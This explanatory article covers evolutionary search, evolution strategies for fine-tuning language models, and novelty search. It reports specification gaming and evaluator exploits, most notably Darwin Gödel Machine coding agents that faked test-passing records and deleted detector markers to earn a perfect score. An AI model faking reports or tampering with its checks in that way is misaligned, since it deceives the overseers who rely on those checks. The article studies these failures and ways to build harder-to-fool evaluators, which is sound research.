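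A written score also leaves out whatever the designer didn't think of. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved lens system that was twice as good as earlier designs by its formal specification, but one lens was more than 20 metres thick. A heavy body would automatically count against an animal, because the animal has to carry and feed it. In software, thickness counts against a design only if somebody writes that penalty into the score or the simulated world.

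### Rewarding simpler functions

The designer also decides how much to reward partial success. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested how much this matters in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), using the digital organisms of Avida. Avida doesn't pick parents from a ranking, but its organisms need energy to run their instructions, and the researchers chose which calculations earned extra energy. An organism with more energy runs faster and copies itself sooner.

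Each population started with 3,600 identical copies of a program of 50 instructions. Fifteen of these were necessary for copying, and the other 35 were blanks. Copying errors could replace an instruction with any of 26 kinds, or insert or delete one. Only one kind, *nand*, did any logic. It returns 0 if two bits are both 1, and otherwise returns 1. A program could combine nands to perform nine logic functions that the researchers rewarded.

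EQU, the hardest function, compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they don't. It takes at least five nands, and the shortest program the researchers managed to write for it had 19 instructions. In the standard environment, a function that needed *n* nands multiplied an organism's energy by 2^n, so the two easiest functions doubled it and EQU multiplied it by 32. An organism got no reward if even one bit was wrong, and it could collect each reward only once in its life.

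The researchers then changed which functions earned energy and kept everything else the same.

| Functions that earned energy | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven of the eight simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the bottom row failed even though they went through more genotypes, about 21.5 million different ones on average, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions earned energy. They went through more because their genomes were smaller and their generations shorter. Zero successes in 50 populations doesn't prove that EQU could never evolve this way, and a true success rate of up to about 6% per population would be compatible with the result. But the difference between 23 successes and 0 is far too large to be luck. These populations failed for the same reason that the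 all-or-nothing version of the 100-bit example is hopeless, which is that selection can't build on partial success when it earns no credit.

No particular simpler function was essential. Each of the 36 environments in the middle row left a different function or pair of functions unrewarded, and EQU evolved at least once in all of them. The rewards also did not determine the route to EQU. Lenski and colleagues traced one lineage through the 111 mutational steps that led to EQU and found that 45 improved fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 reduced it. The last step before EQU destroyed the organism's ability to do NAND, one of the easiest functions, and cut its fitness by more than half. When the researchers undid that mutation in the first organism with EQU, the organism could no longer do EQU. It needed 35 of its 60 instructions for EQU, and 22 of those 35 were also necessary for simpler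 functions.

Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to complain that they had "stacked the deck" by making the simpler functions useful. They replied that evolutionary theory requires this, since complex features are supposed to develop from simpler ones that were already useful. That is a good reply about biology, but someone who wants to evolve an AI system still has to know which simpler abilities lead to the one they want, or build a world in which such abilities are useful anyway. The logic functions of two inputs are easy to list and rank by difficulty, but nobody has a list like that for scientific research or ordinary conversation, and a plausible guess can lead the search into a dead end.

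### Exploited scores

Partial credit creates another problem, because a candidate may earn it in a way the designer never intended. Lehman and colleagues asked people in the field for stories of surprising results, received 90, and published 32. Several date from the 1990s and involve small programs by today's standards.

Peter Krcah wanted to evolve creatures that jump, and he first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some runs produced tall towers that stood still. He then changed the score to the height reached by the block that had started lowest. The best creatures now scored nearly ten times as well, but they didn't jump either. They had a few large blocks on top of a long pole, and they toppled head first, which swung the foot of the pole into the air.

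Another system, GenProg, repaired faulty programs by evolving them, with the number of passed tests as the score. When researchers gave it a broken sorting program, it produced one that always returned an empty list. This passed because the tests checked only whether the output was in order, and an empty list counts as ordered. In a different experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct answers, which were stored in files. Many programs suddenly got perfect scores because one of them had deleted the answer files, and the test gave every program full marks when those files were missing.

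In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the cable that stops aircraft when they land on a carrier. Solutions that seemed near-perfect appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing.

Charles Ofria tried to stop Avida organisms from evolving to replicate faster. He tested every mutant in a separate environment and deleted those that replicated faster than their parents. Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to rise, because the organisms had evolved not to replicate when they received the inputs he used in the test. Certain tasks sped up replication, and after he randomised the inputs, the organisms evolved to perform those tasks only some of the time, so some passed the test by chance. He finally solved the problem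 by tracking replication rates along whole lineages.

Random changes produced a few programs that scored well for the wrong reason, and the evolutionary process copied them because of their scores. None of them understood the test or intended to cheat. Exploits like these exist only where a designer wants one thing and measures another, so nature has no exact counterpart. Ray's Tierra also set no task, so a parasite there that copies itself by using another program's code is simply a successful replicator.

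The stories don't show how often this happens, because Lehman and colleagues picked the best ones. They say that the mismatch between what people mean to select and what they actually select is probably the most common kind of surprise in the field. Some of the other surprises were welcome. In one experiment, researchers evolved walking styles for a six-legged robot, covering every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. The search found a way to walk with no feet on the ground, which the researchers had assumed was impossible. The robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows, which would be a good way for a robot with damaged feet to move.

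### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Language models can propose much more elaborate changes than random mutation can, including changes to the software that produces the evidence for their scores. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a Gödel machine, which would change itself only after proving the change was an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible for real software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

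An agent in this system consists of a language model and the code around it, such as tools for running commands and editing files. The language model stays fixed while the surrounding code evolves.

1. The archive starts with one simple agent.
2. The system picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
3. The parent looks at the records of its own test performance, proposes a new feature, and writes it into a copy of its code.
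4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks, starting with ten and adding more if it does well.
5. If the new agent works and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it is worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on a benchmark called SWE-bench, up from 20%. On another, Polyglot, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included better editing tools and making several attempts at a task before choosing the best one. Two simpler versions of the system did worse. One had the original agent make all the changes, and the other kept only the latest agent.

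There is good evidence that these gains were mostly real. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a benchmark not used in its evolution, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. An agent that had only found a quirk in SWE-bench would be unlikely to do so well on another benchmark. The evolved code also did better when the researchers replaced the language model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solving 59.5% of a set of SWE-bench tasks compared with 19% for the original code.

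The tampering occurred in a separate experiment. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that agents sometimes wrote fake records of passing tests that they had never run. An agent would later read its fake record and proceed as if its changes had passed. Zhang and colleagues tried to remove this behaviour through evolution. Their software added markers to the log whenever an agent really used a tool. If those markers appeared in text the language model had written itself, the model was imitating tool use. An agent could score up to 2 points, one for avoiding such imitation and one for actually using tools throughout.

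Over 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 with honest improvements, such as removing claims from its output about tools it hadn't used. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes in its lineage, by removing the markers despite instructions not to change them. The detector looked for those markers, so it found no imitation even though the agent's underlying problem remained.

Zhang and colleagues hid the detector's code from the agents and found that this kind of exploit was more frequent when the agents could see it. But hiding the code couldn't protect the score completely, because the detector relied on logs that the agents' code produced. GenProg's deleted answer files had the same weakness. The researchers caught the tampering because the archive records every change to every agent, so they could look up what the agent with the perfect score had done.

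*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one successor to the system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides evolution with a measure of an agent's whole clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. This measure is closer to the long-run definition of biological fitness than a single test score is, but it still requires a trustworthy test of how good the descendants are.

### Can better evaluators solve the problem?

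Nearly every exploit described so far had a fix. Sims started the clock at a different point, for example, and Ofria tracked lineages. It is reasonable to hope that designers will learn from such cases and write evaluators without loopholes.

Recent cases suggest that it is hard to write a fitness function that rewards only what the developer wants. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony et al., 2026) examined 600 evolutionary runs in which a language model edited programs. One task was to schedule 300 database transactions efficiently. The best program scored five times as high as the baseline, which was the best of many programs that the model wrote independently, but it scheduled only 3 of the transactions. In the worst run, the top 69 programs all used this exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the same score. When the researchers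 counted only complete schedules, the best program from the same search method beat the baseline by only about 2%.

Three of the five evaluators in the study accepted programs that skipped most of the task. On a task about sending data cheaply between computing centres, one program delivered all the data but supplied its own false figures for the cost. It gave the same figures on every run, so only a comparison with the real network revealed the problem.

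*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports two similar failures. The evolved programs had to choose what a language model should keep in a limited working memory. The evaluator accepted each program's list of items to keep without checking that it was the right length for the memory. After the researchers fixed this, they had to discard the top result of a later run as a second exploit, because the search software hadn't enforced the limits on which code the language model guiding the search could change.

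A long search makes rare exploits likely. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the evaluator. Among 100 candidates, the chance of at least one exploit is about 1%. Among 8,000, the number Oved and colleagues generated for each combination of task and method, it is about 55%. Even one can affect later generations, because its high score makes it a parent. An evaluator that works well for checking a few programs by hand may therefore fail in an evolutionary search.

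One response is to have another AI system look for exploits. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a second agent reads the code of each successful candidate and judges whether it really solves the problem. If it doesn't, the candidate can't become a parent. This should prevent an obvious exploit from taking over a population. But the second agent is part of the evaluator, so the search will favour any exploit that it misses. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes a milder version for AlphaEvolve. Before each experiment starts, an agent checks it for known kinds of exploit. The paper still lists diagnosing exploits among the jobs that slow mathematicians down.

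Some tasks do have evaluators that are very hard to fool. In the study by Oved and colleagues, the two evaluators that were not fooled were for geometry problems, such as packing circles into a square. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) uses a similar problem to explain how such an evaluator works. The evolved code only proposes the positions of the circles' centres. The evaluator rejects badly formed answers and calculates the radius itself, so the code cannot report a false one.

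The same approach works whenever success can be completely defined and the evaluator can check it without relying on anything the candidate can alter. Formal proofs qualify because a proof checker such as Lean verifies every step. So do many finite mathematical objects, such as the sets of points and the multiplication methods that AlphaEvolve searched for. A sorting program also qualifies if the evaluator checks that the output is in order and contains exactly the same items as the input, and keeps its own copy of the input where the program can't alter it. EQU was also a good test because all 32 bits had to be right.

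*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives a longer list of suitable areas: algorithms, proofs, code, compiler optimisation and benchmarks. The list is too broad if it includes all code and all benchmarks, because the scheduler that skipped 297 transactions still had an excellent benchmark score.

Evaluators for mathematical problems can also be exploited. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve do this when evaluators checked a condition at only finitely many of the infinitely many points where it had to hold. For instance, a function that must never be negative can dip below zero between the points checked. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) warns that an apparently perfect score can come from a weak set of tests. Even a valid proof helps only if it proves the statement the mathematician had in mind.

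Making an evaluator stricter can also make it less useful for evolution. A proof checker's verdict is all or nothing, and none of the 50 populations given that kind of reward evolved EQU. Georgiev and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for arrangements of cylinders that all touch each other. They could have scored each arrangement by the number of cylinders that touched, but a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better because it also rewarded near misses. Such a score always differs somewhat from the real goal, because near misses don't meet it.

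In mathematics, a good way around this is to use a forgiving score during the search and a strict check on the final result. Georgiev and colleagues did this for a problem about sets that contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found the sets, a second AI system wrote a proof about their size, and in three dimensions a third system turned that proof into one that Lean could check. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for the system they were using in 2025, so they checked it by hand. A strict final check keeps people from mistaking an exploit for a discovery, although the search can still waste time on exploits.

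The decisive test of a walking robot is to build it and see whether it walks. No test is as decisive for an AI system meant to give good advice or behave well in unanticipated situations. People or other AI systems have to judge a sample of its behaviour, and a candidate can do well on the sample without being good at the job. Sakana AI reports that two years of building evolutionary systems have produced changes that "pass benchmarks but fail in deployment", and calls such failures the central engineering problem of self-improving AI.

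## Training neural networks by evolution instead of gradients

Evolution strategies (ES) can train neural networks with billions of weights, using only a score for each trial. Until recently, most researchers believed the method couldn't work on networks this large.

### One step of an evolution strategy

An evolution strategy keeps one vector of numbers, θ, which here holds all the weights of a network. Each generation goes as follows.

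1. The program makes *N* copies of θ and adds random noise to each. The noise is σ × ε, where ε is a new random vector as long as θ, and σ sets how large the noise is.
2. It runs each altered network and records the score, f(θ + σε).
3. It moves θ toward the noise that went with high scores and away from the noise that went with low ones. Then it deletes the copies.

As a formula, with α for the step size and Σ for the sum over all the copies, the update is:

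θ ← θ + α · (1/Nσ) · Σ f(θ + σε) · ε

The mutations are random and f is an ordinary fitness function, but the program forms the next θ by combining all the candidates it tried, weighted by score. No candidate survives to become a parent, whereas the best walking creatures did.

To illustrate the formula, consider a single weight x with f(x) = −(x − 2)², which is highest at x = 2. Suppose x starts at 0, with σ = 0.5 and two copies, one with ε = +1 and one with ε = −1.

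- The first copy is at 0.5 and scores −(−1.5)² = −2.25. Multiplied by +1, that is −2.25.
- The second is at −0.5 and scores −(−2.5)² = −6.25. Multiplied by −1, that is +6.25.
- The sum is 4, and Nσ = 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the estimate is 4.

Calculus gives the slope as −2(x − 2), which is also 4 at x = 0. With α = 0.1, the weight moves to 0.4 and the score rises from −4 to −2.56. The procedure itself requires neither calculus nor the formula for f.

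The estimate is exact here because f is quadratic. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) shows that for any quadratic function, a mirrored pair like this one gives the exact slope along its direction. For other functions, the estimate usually has an error that shrinks with σ. If f(x) = x³, the same pair at x = 0 gives an estimate of 0.25, although the true slope is 0. Reducing σ to 0.1 lowers the estimate to 0.01.

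Mirroring also prevents the weight from moving the wrong way when every copy is changed in the same direction. Suppose both copies had drawn ε = +1 in the first example. Both would score −2.25, and the estimate would be −4.5. The weight would move away from 2, because a negative score pushes the weight in the opposite direction from the change that produced it, and every score in this example is negative. If the program first subtracted the average score, the estimate would be 0 and the weight would stay where it is. Practical versions of ES therefore use mirrored pairs or compare each score with the rest of the population.

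### One number per trial

Gradient training computes its slopes with backpropagation. This algorithm runs the network once, then works backwards through every operation, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much each weight affected the result. The whole process takes roughly as much computation as three ordinary runs, regardless of how many weights there are.

An ES trial returns one number. The formula multiplies that number by the noise in each weight, so the estimate for any one weight also contains the effects of the noise in all the others. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that if f is close to linear near θ, the average squared error from *N* mirrored pairs is (d + 1)/N times the squared length of the true gradient, where *d* is the number of weights. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, an ordinary component of a language model, has almost 17 million weights. With 30 pairs, the error would be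 about 750 times as long as the gradient.

Evolution strategies (ES) are much worse suited than backpropagation to most of the work of training a language model. When a network learns to predict text, the loss has a slope with respect to every weight. Backpropagation uses those slopes to update the weights, while ES wastes that information by ignoring it.

Evolution strategies (ES) and gradient methods are more closely matched when the score can't be differentiated. For example, if a program marks a language model's solution right or wrong, backpropagation can't go through the marking program. The usual gradient method in such cases is reinforcement learning (RL), which samples several answers and then uses backpropagation to make the better-scoring ones more likely. RL, like ES, therefore gets only one number per answer. The main difference is that RL varies the model's outputs, choosing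 each word partly by chance, while ES randomly changes the weights once before running the network.

Evolution strategies (ES) have an advantage over reinforcement learning (RL) when rewards come late. If the reward comes only after a thousand steps, RL has to work out which of a thousand partly random choices led to it. ES makes only one random choice, the noise in the weights, however long the task is.

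ES also works when part of the system isn't differentiable, such as when the weights are whole numbers or the network calls an ordinary program. Its trials are easy to run in parallel. Computers generate "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed, so one machine can recreate another's noise from the seed alone. Thousands of machines can therefore split the work by exchanging one seed and one score per trial, whereas machines that split the work of backpropagation have to exchange gradients as large as the network. ES needs less memory too, because it doesn't store the intermediate results that backpropagation uses to compute gradients.

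In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI showed how much time this parallelism could save. They used 1,440 processor cores to teach a simulated humanoid to walk in about ten minutes. ES matched a standard RL method on most Atari games, but it needed three to ten times as much data. Their networks were tiny by today's standards, and for several years afterwards the largest networks anyone trained this way had only a few million weights.

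### Tuning language models with a population of 30

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used ES to fine-tune every weight of language models with up to 14 billion weights. Fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned from large amounts of text and trains it further on a narrower task. The main task was Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model has to combine several given numbers to reach a target.

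Earlier work had used populations of 10,000 or more on far smaller networks. Qiu and colleagues used a population of 30. They kept the same ES settings for every model but tuned the settings separately for each RL method. In the first version of the paper, one model with 3 billion weights solved 60.5% of the puzzles after training with ES and 32.5% after the best RL run.

That gap narrowed in a revised version from February 2026, which adds stronger implementations of RL. The best of them reaches 43.8% on the same model. On the smallest model, the best RL result rose from 0.5% to 13.5%, compared with 14.4% for ES. ES still beat RL on all seven models in the Countdown tests, by 0.9 to 16.7 percentage points. On standard mathematics tests, Qiu and colleagues describe ES only as competitive with RL, though they note that people had extensively refined the RL recipes for mathematics, while their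 own version of ES was about as simple as possible. They also used ES to raise a model's accuracy on Sudoku from 2.5% to 69.5%, but did not run RL for comparison.

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used the ES code from that work to compare ES with GRPO, a widely used RL method that scores each answer against other answers to the same question. The comparison covered two small models on four tasks. GRPO was ahead in seven of the eight cases, by no more than about 4 points except on Countdown with a Llama model, where it led by 22.

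The two studies share two models on Countdown, so it is possible to see where they disagree.

| Model | Study | ES | Best RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues (revised) | 16.8% | 14.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues (revised) | 37.3% | 31.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |

On the Llama model, the two studies report similar results for ES and differ almost entirely on how well RL can do. On the Qwen model, both methods did much better in the second study, so the set-ups must also differ in some other way. A large lead for ES on this puzzle may therefore partly reflect a weak RL run. ES gave consistent results on Llama, though not on Qwen. The Llama consistency can be read in its favour, because a method that gives similar results for different teams is useful even if a well-tuned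 rival can beat it.

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, compared ES and GRPO using equal amounts of computation and found that the better method depends on how many attempts a model gets. They trained three models on school mathematics and tested them on that and five other tasks. For a Llama model with 3 billion weights, average accuracy on a single attempt was 44.1% before training, 47.1% after GRPO and 45.9% after ES. When at least one correct answer in 32 attempts counted as a success, the figures were 78.6%, 77.0% and 80.4%, so GRPO slightly reduced the model's chance of finding the answer at all.

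In 15 of 18 comparisons with 16 or 32 attempts, GRPO left the model worse than before training. Ba and colleagues explain that GRPO concentrates a model on fewer kinds of answer, while ES keeps more variety. More attempts help only if something can pick out the correct one, as an automatic checker can in mathematics. GRPO did better with a single attempt, which is the relevant measure for a user who reads only one answer. ES slightly lowered the single-attempt average of the largest of the three models, from 60.1% to 59.6%.

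### Large weight changes and forgetting

Abdi and colleagues also tested whether the models kept their earlier skills. After each stage of Countdown training, they gave one model HellaSwag, a test of common sense in which it chooses a plausible ending for a description. Under ES, the model's accuracy on HellaSwag eventually fell by about 10% from its best level, and it kept falling after the model had nearly stopped improving at Countdown, at about 200 steps. Under GRPO, accuracy on HellaSwag stayed level.

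They suspected that ES changes the weights too much. After 500 steps, it had moved them about 1,000 times as far from their starting values as GRPO had. ES altered nearly all of the weights, while GRPO left about 95% of them almost unchanged.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, provide a good explanation for the distance. They trained a model with 4 billion weights on four tasks in a row, and found that ES moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO. They argue that nearly all of this movement is a random walk, the path of something that takes each step in a random direction. If the score didn't depend on the weights at all, ES would still keep adding noise to them, and the expected squared distance after *T* steps would be:

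distance² = α² × T × d / N

For the first task, α was 0.00075, *T* was 100, *d* was about 4 billion and *N* was 30. The formula gives a distance of about 87, and the measured distance was 87.3. For all four tasks, 400 steps in total, it gives 173, and the measured distance was 173.0. The formula contains no information about the tasks, so its accuracy means that very little of the movement was related to learning them.

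Yet the model did learn the tasks. With separate training on each task, ES beat GRPO on three of the four after 100 steps and on all four after 300.

If the score is pictured as height on a hillside that rises to the north and is level from east to west, GRPO moves north. ES gets equally far north but also drifts a long way east or west, which doesn't change its height. A language model has billions of such level directions. This would explain why the changes made by the two methods were almost at right angles to each other, and why Hoy and colleagues could move in a straight line from one trained model to the other without a sharp drop in accuracy. It also helps explain how a population of 30 can be enough, since most of the enormous error in the estimated slope lies in directions that hardly affect the score.

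Ba and colleagues similarly found that they could undo all the small weight changes ES had made, which accounted for between 78% and 93% of the altered weights in four models, with little effect on the task. They also found that smaller populations can be enough for larger models. On a model with half a billion weights, a population of 16 did noticeably worse than one of 64, but with 3 billion weights there was almost no difference. They suggest that a larger pretrained model has more possible improvements close to its starting weights, so random noise is more likely to produce one.

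However, a change in the weights that barely affects one task may strongly affect another, so random drift can damage other skills. In the study by Hoy and colleagues, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% over the four tasks under ES and rose to 78.3% under GRPO. On a test of following instructions, scores rose by 2.2 points under ES and fell by 1.3 under GRPO. With 300 steps per task instead of 100, the model trained with ES clearly got worse at the tasks it had learned first.

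Ba and colleagues dispute that ES generally causes forgetting. In their experiments ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO, but the models mostly kept their other skills. They think the forgetting that Abdi and colleagues saw was overfitting, in which the model adapted too closely to its 200 training examples. They also note that the evidence came from one model, one training task and one test of earlier skills, which is a reasonable objection to a title as general as "Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting". Overfitting probably isn't the full explanation, because the same model kept its commonsense ability when trained with GRPO on the same small number of examples. Hoy and colleagues also used 200 examples per task and found a similar contrast between ES and GRPO on MMLU.

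The random-walk formula suggests three ways to shorten the walk: fewer steps, smaller steps or a larger population. Quadrupling the population, for example, halves the distance but takes four times as much computation. ES should therefore be safest for short periods of tuning, and less suitable for a model that has to keep learning for months, unless large populations become much cheaper to run.

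### EGGROLL and populations of a million

In plain ES, a large population is slow to run mainly because of the noise. Every member needs its own random number for every weight, so a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix needs almost 17 million of them per member. The graphics processors that run neural networks are faster when they can reuse the same numbers for many calculations than when they have to fetch new ones each time.

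*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduces EGGROLL, a method that avoids drawing a separate random number for every entry in each population member's noise matrix. It draws two random vectors, *a* and *b*, and builds the matrix by multiplying every entry of *a* by every entry of *b*. If *a* is (1, −2) and *b* is (3, 1), the matrix has the rows (3, 1) and (−6, −2). Every row is a multiple of *b*, so the matrix has rank one. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, EGGROLL needs 8,192 random numbers per member instead of about 17 million.

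It also never has to write the noise matrix out. When a layer with weights *W* receives an input *x*, the altered layer should return:

(W + σE)x = Wx + σ · a · (b·x)

Here *E* is the noise matrix, and b·x is a single number. Wx takes the most computation, but it uses the same weights for every member of the population, so the processor can calculate it for all of them together and add a quick correction for each. For models with a billion weights, this made training with large populations more than a hundred times as fast as plain ES. EGGROLL reached up to 91% of the speed at which the same hardware could run the network without training it.

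Rank-one noise lets each member vary the matrix in only a very limited way, but the update adds up the noise from many members, and a sum of thousands of rank-one matrices can be any matrix. Kaya and Hashemi calculated that for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, rank-one noise makes the squared error of the estimate only 0.098% larger than full noise does. They also constructed a function on which EGGROLL moves away from the peak instead of toward it, so the shortcut isn't always safe. But in their tests on language models, a higher rank brought no reliable improvement. The size of the noise, σ, mattered much more, and making it four times as large cut the reward by 70 to 100%.

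Because each trial took little computation, Sarkar and colleagues could use a population of 1,048,576 on a single graphics processor. They used it to train a language model from scratch, which is much harder for ES than fine-tuning because the network starts with no useful abilities. They chose a network that suits ES but would be awkward to train with backpropagation. It has six layers, reads text one character at a time, and uses only 8-bit whole numbers. Instead of the usual curved functions between layers, it relies on the fact that an 8-bit number stops at its largest possible value.

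The evolved network scored 3.40 bits per byte, and a network trained by backpropagation scored 3.58. The score is the average number of bits the model needs to identify the next byte of text, so lower is better, and random guessing would score 8. Too many things differed in the experiment to conclude that evolution beat gradients at training a language model.

Unlike the evolved network, the one trained by backpropagation was a Transformer, the standard design for language models, with ordinary decimal weights. Sarkar and colleagues label its training "backprop SGD". If that means plain stochastic gradient descent, it is a weak baseline, because people normally train Transformers with more elaborate methods such as Adam. Both networks used the same amount of text per step, but the evolved one needed about 180 times as many processor-hours. Both scores are poor, since large language models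 get below 1 bit per byte on similar text.

A fair test of the two training methods would use the same network for both, with equal computation and the best available version of each. Sarkar and colleagues did show, however, that ES can train a language model from scratch, and that a large enough population can learn more from a fixed amount of text by using more computation. That could be valuable if training text became scarcer than computing power. The large population was essential, as the same network did far worse with only two members.

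The fine-tuning results are easier to interpret because both methods used the same model and hardware. On Countdown, a model with 1.5 billion weights reached 35% with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO in the same time on one processor. However, this was an RWKV model, which needs little memory for each answer it writes, so EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once, while GRPO had enough memory for only 64. On Transformers, Sarkar and colleagues report about the same performance for both methods. They also used EGGROLL to tune an RWKV model with 14 billion weights, which would have needed too much memory with GRPO. Its accuracy on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 13% to 30%.

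ES can still be made more efficient. EGGROLL tests its noise in mirrored pairs, so each direction takes two trials. Kaya and Hashemi's variant, LOO-ROLL, tests each direction once and compares its score with the average of all the others. Given equal time, it improved on EGGROLL in 11 of 14 settings. On school mathematics, a model with 14 billion weights went from 71.2% to 79.1%. With an equal number of trials, the two methods were nearly always too close to separate, so almost all of the gain came from fitting more updates into each hour. These results show that ES is improving, but they don't show that it has overtaken gradients, because Kaya and Hashemi didn't compare LOO-ROLL with RL.

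### Does ES exploit rewards less?

Qiu and colleagues argue that ES is inherently less likely than RL to exploit a faulty reward. If so, this would matter more than any of these differences in speed, and it would ease the problem of exploited scores that recurs throughout the history of evolutionary search.

The evidence comes from an experiment in which a model with 7 billion weights was rewarded for short answers, but not for correct ones. GRPO sometimes produced brief strings of meaningless symbols, until a strong enough penalty was added for moving away from the original model's behaviour. ES received similar rewards without this penalty, yet never produced the symbols in four runs at each setting. It also changed the model's behaviour less. In two settings with almost the same reward, 0.919 for ES and 0.911 for GRPO, the KL divergence from the original model, the usual measure of such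 change, was 0.81 for ES and 1.59 for GRPO.

The proposed explanation is that ES searches for a region of weights in which noisy copies score well on average, rather than for the single set of weights with the highest score, so it shouldn't settle on an exploit that works only for very precise weights. Suppose honest behaviour scores 1 point over a wide range of some weight, and an exploit scores 10 points over a narrow one. If the narrow range is a twentieth of σ wide, only about 2% of the noisy copies land in it, even when the search is centred on it. The exploit then adds about 0.2 points to the average, far less than honest behaviour does. If the range is 2σ wide, about 68% of the copies land in it, which brings the average to at least 6.8, and the search favours the exploit.

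Averaging therefore protects only against fragile exploits, and many of the exploits that evolution has found are robust. Karl Sims accidentally evolved towers that gained speed by falling over, and a slightly taller or thinner tower falls over just as well. The protection also depends on the noise being large. Sarkar and colleagues prove that when σ is small enough for the size of the network, the ES update approaches the ordinary gradient of the same score. ES then follows that gradient even when it leads to an exploit.

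The experiment tested only one model on one task, and the people who developed the method ran it. Its result for drift also doesn't hold in every case. When Hoy and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, its answers in chemistry typically shifted about 30 times as much under ES as under GRPO. A more convincing test would train models with both methods to equal scores on a range of tasks whose evaluators have known flaws, then count how many of the models exploit those flaws. It would also have to vary the noise level σ, since exploits should become more common as σ gets smaller if the explanation is right.

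Even if ES did well on that test, someone would still have to write the objective f before the first trial, because the update contains it. ES replaces the gradient as the means of finding out which changes raise the score. Hugging Face's *Qwen2.5 Math 7B ES*, the description of a model tuned with ES on mathematics problems, includes an example among its limitations. The reward depended only on the final answer, so the model earned full marks for correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. RL with the same reward would also have given those answers full marks.

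## Selecting for novelty instead of a goal

Novelty search rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. It can solve a problem better than selecting directly for the goal when the goal's score leads the search in the wrong direction.

### Deceptive scores

A score is *deceptive* when candidates that score better need more changes to reach the solution. Suppose a robot has to leave a maze whose exit is 10 metres north of the start. A corridor runs north but ends at a wall 2 metres short of the exit, and the only way out starts by heading south. The obvious fitness function scores each robot by how close to the exit it stops.

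A robot that walks up the corridor stops 2 metres from the exit. A robot that has learned the first stretch of the real route stops 14 metres away, so it scores worse than one that never moved. After some generations, the population consists of robots at the wall, and selection has removed those that had made a useful start.

A deceptive score rewards changes that lead away from the goal, whereas the Avida populations rewarded only for EQU got no reward for progress until EQU itself evolved. Evolution can get past a harmful step or two, such as the one just before EQU, but a maze may require many in a row, and selection works against each one.

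Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue in *Abandoning Objectives* that deception is more likely with more ambitious goals, because it is harder to tell in advance which intermediate results, or *stepping stones*, lead to them. They compare deception to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart, so you first have to push them together to get free.

### How novelty search works

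For robots in a maze, novelty search goes as follows.

1. The program runs each robot and records a *behaviour description*, a list of numbers that summarises what the robot did. Lehman and Stanley used the position where it stopped.
2. It compares this description with those of the rest of the population and of earlier robots stored in an *archive*.
3. It finds the *k* most similar descriptions and averages their distances. That average is the robot's novelty.
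4. Robots with high novelty become parents, and any robot above a set threshold also goes into the archive.
5. The program checks whether a robot has reached the exit, but only to know when to stop.

As a formula, step 3 is:

novelty(x) = (1/k) × (sum of the distances from x to its k nearest neighbours)

With *k* = 3, a robot that stops at the crowded wall, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres from its nearest neighbours, has a novelty of 0.2. A robot that stops in an empty passage, 4, 5 and 6 metres from its nearest neighbours, has a novelty of 5, even if the passage leads away from the exit. Once enough robots have stopped in that passage, stopping there is no longer novel and the search moves on. The archive makes the search less likely to return there later.

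Novelty search has far fewer possibilities to explore than there are networks, because it treats all networks that produce the same behaviour as one. A huge number of different networks will get a robot stuck in the same corner, for example. Simple behaviours also run out. A walking creature can fall over in only so many ways, and after that it has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

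### The maze experiments

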